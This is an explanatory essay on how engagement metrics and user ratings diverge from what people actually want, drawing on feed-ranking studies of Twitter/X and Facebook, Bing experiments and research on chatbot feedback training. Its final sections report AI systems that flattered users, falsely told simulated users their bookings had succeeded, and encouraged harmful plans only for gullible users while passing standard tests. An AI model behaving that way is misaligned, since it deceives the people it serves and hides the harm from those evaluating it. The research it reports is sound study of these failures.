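Content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more valuable to the reflective self. Suppose *v* = 2 + *p*, with *W* and *q* as before. As *p* rises from zero, sessions lengthen and utility rises from 5 to about 6.5 when *p* is 0.55. Utility then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and sessions last 14.5 items. A company that increased engagement would therefore raise utility at first, but it couldn't tell from session lengths when further increases began to lower utility.

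Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement can fail the user in only two ways. Either the content with the longest sessions is more moreish than the content that would be best for the user, or it holds the user's interest for longer but is worth less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. The second failure can happen even to someone with no impulsive self. If *p* is zero and the company switches to content that raises *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers *v* from 2 to 1.3, sessions double to 10 items while utility falls from 5 to 3.

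They also give a limit on the damage. If *p* is never more than α, and the average value of the available content is always within β of some figure *v*₀, then choosing the content with the longest sessions costs the user at most

2β*T* + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where *T* is the session length with the content that is best for the user. With α and β both 0.05, *v*₀ = 2 and *T* = 5, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a utility of roughly 5. So engagement works well for a company whose content is barely moreish and all about equally valuable. The difficulty is that the company can't confirm either condition from session lengths.

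The model assumes that tastes don't change, habits don't form, and users can accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit. More importantly, its utility formula gives no weight to what the impulsive self enjoys. If someone laughs at forty silly videos and later calls the evening wasted, the formula doesn't count the enjoyment. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is reasonable if satisfaction means considered judgement, but less so if it means momentary liking. Viewing data can't settle which kind of satisfaction a company ought to care about.

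### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that try to work out a person's goals from their actions. The usual starting point is that the person acts to maximise some reward, perhaps with random mistakes. But even if people were perfectly rational, as Rawat and Rust explain, their behaviour would not determine what they want. Suppose *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. One can replace it with

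*r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected value of *h*(*s*′)) − *h*(*s*)

without changing what the person does. Here *s*′ is the situation that follows, *h* is any function of the situation, and β is now the weight that the person gives to the next step compared with the present one. The change moves reward from one step to another along the way.

Suppose a viewer always sits through the recap before the next episode of a series. They may enjoy recaps, or they may only want to reach the episode. Both explanations predict the same viewing until the service adds a "skip" button, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to add one.

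Economists infer rewards from behaviour by adding assumptions. For instance, they may assume that people's expectations match the real probabilities and that the reward for one action in each situation is already known. Rawat and Rust warn that this last assumption is "far from innocuous", because a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. Another solution, which the skip button provides on a small scale, is to observe the same person in two environments. If actions have sufficiently different consequences in each, a rational person's behaviour reveals their rewards up to a constant.

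Experiments are no longer enough to infer what people want once we allow that people may be irrational in unknown ways, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

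Someone who scrolls through videos until two in the morning every night may want to sleep but have poor self-control, which is the obvious explanation. They could also be perfectly rational and want exactly this, want the exact opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it, or want nothing at all and scroll anyway. Each explanation can be specified so that it predicts the same actions in every possible circumstance, so no further observation can rule any of them out.

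Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, the absurd explanations are very simple. "This person wants exactly what they do" requires little more than a description of what they do, whereas the explanation about poor self-control also requires an account of how human self-control fails. Reversing all of a person's wants and having the planner reverse them back adds almost no code, so simplicity can't distinguish what people want from its opposite.

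The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer only informal arguments that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. For example, they note that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, so a full account of someone's biases would have to include many choices that their behaviour doesn't settle.

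In the comments on Armstrong's blog post about the theorem, one reader objects that a few natural assumptions eliminate most of the absurd explanations. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, which seems enough to reject the theory that people want the opposite of what they do. Armstrong agrees that any particular theory is easy to reject, but replies that a vast number remain and that nobody has written down the necessary assumptions in enough detail. In their 2017 paper, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. They hope that a small set of such shared assumptions, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

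For everyday products, the reader's objection seems strong. If the person who scrolls until two also sets a bedtime alarm and installs an app that blocks videos, most of us would conclude that they want to sleep. We would be assuming that plans people make calmly in advance show what they want better than what they do during a session. Kleinberg and colleagues make much the same assumption, which lets them learn something from the number of people who open an app. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite earlier work that inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. That work found that treating mistakes as random noise isn't safe, because people who repeat a mistake then appear to want it.

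Modest assumptions therefore recover much of what the theorem seems to rule out. But these assumptions have to come from outside the behavioural record, as Sen argued about consistency, and a company that makes the wrong ones may not find out from its logs.

### What it costs to steer an algorithm

Users who know that an algorithm is learning from them could try to teach it what they want through their behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies how much this would burden them. In Shirali's model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm looks for the items that will get the most engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type after every response.

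One of Shirali's examples is a person who opens a music app at work to hear something calm but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose they listen to the singer for 10 minutes on average and to calm music for 4. If they accept every recommendation, an algorithm that maximises listening time will not offer calm music. For calm music to produce more listening time, they have to accept the singer less than 40% of the time. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later. Getting calm music is harder still if many other users do want the singer, because the algorithm starts from data about all users.

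Shirali measures the burden on users by how far ahead they must plan for steering the algorithm to be worthwhile. Each type of user has a critical horizon, and people who plan beyond it can get the algorithm to serve their interests. For people who plan less far ahead, refusing items isn't worthwhile, so they end up going along with what the algorithm was built to maximise. The critical horizon can be long, but Shirali finds that it shortens considerably when users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings no benefit in itself. The click lets people show that they don't really want an item without refusing it.

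This result is theoretical, and it assumes that the algorithm correctly works out how each type of user behaves and then responds in the way that best serves its own objective. A real "not interested" button would help only if the company's software used the clicks. Steering also makes the record harder to interpret. If a fan refuses a favourite singer all morning, the log looks like dislike, and an algorithm that treated it as dislike might stop recommending the singer in the evening too.

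### Why quick reactions may count for more

The two-selves model explains how engagement can mislead, but not why an algorithm would learn more from the impulsive self than from the reflective one. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) suggests the reason is that quick reactions are easier to predict. They come sooner and more often than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, especially when people are overloaded with information. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly about quick reactions. When it uses those predictions to choose what to show, it provokes more of the same reactions, which become its next training data.

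Lerman uses the term "functional misalignment" for the mismatch between the predictable behaviour that systems optimise for and the human goals the predictions are supposed to serve. "Functional" here means that nothing has broken and nobody intended harm. If Lerman is right, the easiest gains in predictive accuracy come from the behaviour that reveals least about what people value.

Lerman presents this as a framework and a research agenda. It combines two claims that researchers could test separately, that quick reactions are more frequent than considered decisions and that they are easier to predict. The first is hard to doubt. Someone might react to 200 videos in an evening and decide only once, the next morning, that an hour would have been enough. The service gets 200 records of the reactions and possibly none of the decision. It is less obvious that a single quick reaction is easier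 to predict than a single decision. Researchers could test this by training the same model on equal numbers of clicks and next-day ratings and comparing how well it predicts each.

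## Where have the measure and the goal come apart in practice?

Lerman's proposal needs records of both quick reactions and considered judgements about the same items. Companies rarely share such records, but outside researchers can collect some by asking people to install a browser extension. Twitter (now X) suited this approach in early 2023 because it offered two feeds. One came from an algorithm that predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The other listed the latest tweets from the accounts a person followed.

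### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two feeds for 806 US users in February 2023. Each participant installed an extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while hiding the page from view. The researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, saying which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other political side.

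Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one rules out a simple explanation for angry feeds, that people choose to follow angry accounts. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 would put the average tweet in the ranked feed above about 68% of those in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
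|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so by that measure they clearly prefer it. But when asked, they rated its tweets only slightly higher overall than the ones they would have seen without it, and they rated its political tweets lower. The overall gain presumably came from non-political tweets, so the algorithm may do a reasonable job for people who mostly read about other subjects, such as football.

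Readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since companies tend to keep the algorithms that bring people back. This was the only one of the team's five main hypotheses that the data did not support. The team also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' content, and its answers showed a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on how readers interpreted the tweets' authors.

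The team then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed was less partisan than the ranked feed and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety. But most of the change came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the ranked feed.

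So people got a calmer feed partly by seeing less from people they disagree with. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the goal is a pleasant feed or a healthier public debate. The test was also narrow. About half of the available tweets had come from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. When the team broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell much further and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise.

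The audit has other limits. Rating twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling past them, and people may say they don't want angry politics because that seems the respectable answer. The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and this could make the measured differences too small.

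### Later studies of X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values instead of their opinions of particular posts. They collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. The users rated 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts. For each user, the team compared the ranking of the person's values with the ranking of the values in their feed. A negative correlation means the two rankings tend to be opposite.

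People followed accounts whose posts roughly matched their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly opposed to theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study by the same team, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause in how people engage with posts. Likes and reposts correlated with people's values in both parties, at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies to an infuriating post to argue with it may therefore get more posts like it.

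This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The team had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, goes further, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper suggests the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement.

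Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, provides some support for the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as writing that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", or posts designed to provoke anger. According to Bier, in July 2026 X began giving predicted replies fifteen times more weight when the post came from a friend, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He published no data with this claim.

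People's values also indicate their satisfaction less closely than their answers to Milli and colleagues' question do. A person can care deeply about protecting nature and still open X to read about football.

In an experiment in the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the US to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The main sample had 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions.

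Neither switch significantly changed people's reported well-being, which is the result most relevant to satisfaction. If the algorithm's extra engagement came with a large gain or loss in satisfaction, we might expect some sign of it after seven weeks. But questions about life satisfaction are a crude way to detect the effect of changing one app, so there could still be smaller effects in either direction.

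The three studies are largely compatible. In all of them, the algorithm selects posts that differ systematically from those of the accounts people have chosen to follow. Two of the studies report different results on hostility between political groups, but over different timescales. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets and found that people felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked ones. Gauthier and colleagues measured attitudes weeks later and found no change in how much people disliked the other party. These findings can both be true, because a tweet can annoy someone without lastingly changing their opinion of the other party.

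### Null effects in the 2020 election studies

The best-known evidence against strong claims about feed algorithms comes from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The study included more than 20,000 people on each platform. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

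Another experiment in the collaboration showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. This too had no measurable effect on attitudes, according to a review of work on amplification in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

These results make it hard to argue that a few months of engagement ranking turns people against each other. They are less relevant to whether engagement measures satisfaction, because a feed could waste someone's evening without changing their politics. The fall in time spent is also ambiguous. People may have left earlier because the chronological feed was worse, or because it was easier to stop using.

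Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching an algorithm off might do so little. In their experiment, people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and those who switched away kept the accounts they already followed. If Facebook users behaved the same way, years of ranking would still have shaped a chronological feed in 2020. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ in other ways from people who don't.

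Experiments like these also can't show how publishers and politicians respond to a new feed, because the feed changes for only a small share of users and they go on writing for everybody else. Seeing their response requires a change that affects a whole platform.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. He cited research suggesting that interacting with people one cares about is good for well-being, while passively watching videos is less so. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* as "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation".

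*Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, reconstructs how Facebook turned this goal into a metric. Facebook wanted to improve well-being but could not measure it for every post, so it used meaningful interactions as a stand-in. It asked a panel of several thousand people what the most meaningful content they had seen was. Engineers then built a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions, and the News Feed ranked posts partly by its predictions. The company consulted people's stated preferences, but only at the start of this process.

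*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, describes the points system Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point. A reaction, such as an angry face, or a reshare without text earned five. A significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

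Under this system, four long comments from people arguing with each other are worth more than a hundred likes. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had attracted 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or quarrelling about race. If every comment had counted as significant, they would have earned 480,000 points before adjustments. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its videos and its articles about animals and self-care.

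The documents that Hagey and Horwitz saw also record benefits. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Comments, which had long been falling, fell more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. But many users thought the quality of their feeds had fallen when Facebook's data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018. Researchers at the company also wrote that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new system rewarded.

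Publishers and politicians adapted to Facebook's change to its feed. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that, because of the change, its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. An experiment that altered the feeds of a few thousand Poles would not have revealed this, because no party would have rewritten its posts for so small an audience.

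This evidence is detailed but not very rigorous. Political parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own tone, and BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in reversing a change that reduced its traffic. Facebook replied that partisan divisions in the US had been growing long before it existed. Nobody outside the company can compare the 2018 platform with the same platform under the old ranking. Partnership on AI points out that Facebook never published an evaluation of how the change affected well-being, even though well-being was its stated reason for the change.

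### A bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a controlled test in which a bug caused Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to show some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on ads more because the ads looked more useful next to bad results.

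Both numbers mattered to Microsoft's executives, whose long-term goals for Bing included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Judging this test by those goals would have given the team a reason to make the search engine worse.

Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting up the total:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

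A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If poor results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If people then become frustrated and have only 9 sessions a month, the total falls to 19,800, below the original 20,000. A short test could easily end before that drop and show only the increase.

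The team therefore recommended raising sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. It also recommended lowering queries per session, but only if people still complete their tasks, because a drop could also mean they have given up. This is why later Microsoft researchers, such as Hwang and colleagues, checked new measures against sessions per user.

The experiment is strong evidence that queries and revenue can rise when quality falls, because the engineers knew that the results were bad. It is weaker evidence for sessions per user as the replacement, because Kohavi and colleagues do not report how the bug affected that measure. They argue instead that customers would eventually go elsewhere, as they would if a shop raised its prices.

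Revenue can also rise without making results worse. Kohavi's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same title, describes a new layout for Bing's ad titles that raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the US. The increase was large enough to set off an automatic alert for suspected bugs, but this time there was no bug, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. The engineers could not have decided which of the two increases to keep by looking at revenue alone.

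### Honest mistakes and commercial motives

The Bing team misread a number and then changed it. Facebook's case is more complicated because the company had two motives from the beginning. Zuckerberg said publicly that time on Facebook would probably fall, and presented this as an acceptable trade-off. Fortune (2018) reported a drop of roughly 5%, though Partnership on AI traces that figure to a related change to videos at the end of 2017. Hagey and Horwitz report that, internally, staff also worried that comments, likes and original posts had been declining, and hoped the new ranking would reverse this.

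A company's response to a known problem is better evidence of its motives than its earlier announcements. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread far beyond the original poster's friends. In the spring of 2020 the company removed part of the boost for widely reshared posts, but only for civic and health topics. When staff proposed extending this change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a fall in meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

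Hagey and Horwitz present the 2020 decision as a choice of engagement over quality. The person who made it may instead have still believed that these interactions were good for people. But by then the company had its own surveys and memos suggesting otherwise, so it now had a way to notice the mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a company wants only to make users happy, fits Facebook in early 2018 better than in 2020.

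The difference between the measure and the goal would matter less if unhappy users always left, because even a selfish company would then have to satisfy people. A Facebook employee made this argument in a training video, saying people would "probably leave the app if it's bad for them". YouTube's experience gives it some support. According to an account cited by Partnership on AI, viewing fell when YouTube started penalising clickbait (videos whose titles promise more than they deliver), but recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down the Twitter feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

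X may be another example. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, discusses figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in X. They show US users' average time on X rising by almost 40%, starting around July 2026. Bier says X cut down on ragebait that same month. If the figures and Bier's account are right, a less infuriating feed at least did not drive people away. However, the analyst behind the figures also considers the football World Cup and the US elections as possible causes and doesn't rule out a fault in the data.

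### Paying people to leave

Economists have tested more directly whether people benefit from the platforms they keep using. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Asked beforehand how much money they would want for doing this, users gave a median answer of about $100. Deactivation freed up roughly an hour a day, so this comes to about $3.60 per hour freed.

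Participants who left Facebook reported slightly higher well-being than the control group, by about 0.09 standard deviations, although an economist relying on revealed preference would conclude that Facebook was worth a good deal to them. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views. After the experiment, when they were free to return, they used Facebook considerably less than the control group did.

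A later experiment with more than 35,000 users, part of the 2020 election collaboration, found smaller gains. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04. Most users would hardly notice an improvement of this size. Yet people had asked for money to give up something that, on average, was making them feel slightly worse. They may not have been mistaken, because they could have valued Facebook for news or for keeping in touch, which questions about mood would not measure.

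Poor self-control could explain part of the difference. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 smartphone users in the US. They paid one group to spend less time on social media and a few other apps for three weeks. This group still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Another group got a tool for setting daily limits on their own use, which people with perfect self-control would not need. Nobody paid them to use it, but their screen time fell by about 16%.

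The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it roughly indicates how much engagement the two-selves account might explain. If it is about right, people would still want to do most of their scrolling on reflection. A company that treated every minute as equally wanted would be wrong about nearly a third of them, and it could not identify those minutes from its logs.

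Use can also mislead without any failure of self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports an experiment in which US college students put a price, with real money at stake, on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students kept their accounts, the average student wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But the average student was willing to pay to have everyone leave together, about $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

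The two answers are consistent. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes and invitations that everyone else sees, so staying is the better choice as long as the others stay. Many students used the apps largely to avoid being left out, and would have preferred the apps not to exist. A company could correctly infer from each student's behaviour that they wanted to keep the app, without learning that many would have preferred it not to exist. College students are unusually likely to have friends on the same apps, so the effect may be weaker among older people. The effect should hardly arise in web search, where nobody loses much if their friends use a different search engine.

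## Do chatbots trained on people's ratings show the same gap?

Facebook and Twitter had to infer what people thought of a post from their replies and shares, but a chatbot company can ask them. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath its answers, and companies also pay people to compare answers and say which is better. These ratings are stated preferences, so they avoid some of the problems with clicks. A thumbs-up fairly clearly means that the person liked the answer when they read it, but much of what makes advice good or bad happens later.

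### How a rating becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Its developers then train it to imitate example answers, a stage they call supervised fine-tuning. Ratings usually enter after that, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
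2. Engineers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices.
3. The chatbot answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual reward model assumes that

P(a person prefers answer *A* to answer *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

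where *r* is the score. If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each of them half the time. A lead of one point means that 73% should prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. Some methods adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and others can learn from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. All of them make the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer that people approved of.

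Suppose someone describes a quarrel with their sister and asks a chatbot whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner. The chatbot says they were, and they press thumbs-up. The log now contains the question, the answer and "rating = 1". It doesn't show whether walking out did any good, or what the person thinks of the advice a week later, when their sister has stopped answering messages. Nor does it show whether they could judge the answer. They know only their own side of the quarrel, and a paid rater who compares two answers about tax law may not know which one is correct. As with the search for the boiling point of ethanol, what the log does record is accurate.

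Raters also have tastes that developers may not want to reinforce. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of comparisons that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had collected for training. Whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy.

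### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

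OpenAI trains its chatbot with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

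OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though both signals are as accurate as before.

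OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the release. Its standard tests generally looked good, though none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experts who tried it thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

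The trial was a weak check for this fault because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on thumbs had made the chatbot more pleasing at the expense of other qualities, a trial that counted thumbs would have recorded an improvement. Only the expert testers relied on a different kind of judgement.

OpenAI's account is less conclusive about the cause. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says each change may have played a part, including changes to how the chatbot uses memories of past conversations. It reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is better evidence about the measures used to approve the release, which favoured a version the company withdrew within days.

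OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction. A few days later it committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good, a commitment that is easier to check.

### What a chatbot learns from gullible users

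Some months before this episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns mainly from users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, in repeated rounds. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another language model rated its answers as those users might, and training made well-rated answers more likely.

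In one setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Lying was the better strategy because the ratings didn't reflect whether the user had a ticket.

In another setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made most of the users independent people who rewarded sensible advice. The rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their character descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans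 and still gave everyone else sensible advice.

A company would have trouble seeing this in its averages, because approval rises and 98% of users get good answers. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The obvious remedies helped only partly. Adding standard safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying but learned to discourage people from booking, which the judging model was worse at recognising as harmful.

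The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how the gullible ones would react. The experiment therefore can't show how many such people exist or how strongly they would reward bad advice. Companies also use other reward signals, which might prevent much of this behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of users whose approval is a poor guide to their interests, and such a minority plausibly exists.

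### How people rate risky conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how real users rate conversations with Claude that may be bad for them. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, looked for conversations with what it calls disempowerment potential, meaning they could leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to hand over a moral judgement to the chatbot, or get them to act against their own values. An automated system classified 1.5 million conversations and found a severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks, in fewer than one in a thousand.

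The team then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

In a few conversations, there were signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. "It wasn't me," some wrote. Ratings were well below average where people seemed to have acted against their values in this way. But they were above average where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, since someone who doesn't know they have been misled has no reason to press thumbs-down.

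This comparison is observational. Only some people rate their conversations, and people who ask a chatbot to make their relationship decisions may be more generous raters than people who ask it to fix their code. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

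A chatbot does not necessarily pick up the full bias in raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The reward model was less biased than the raw ratings would suggest, but it gave little protection against disempowering answers.

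### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Experiments can show more directly whether people approve of answers that affect them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done, and found that they did so 49% more often than people who answered the same kinds of question. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

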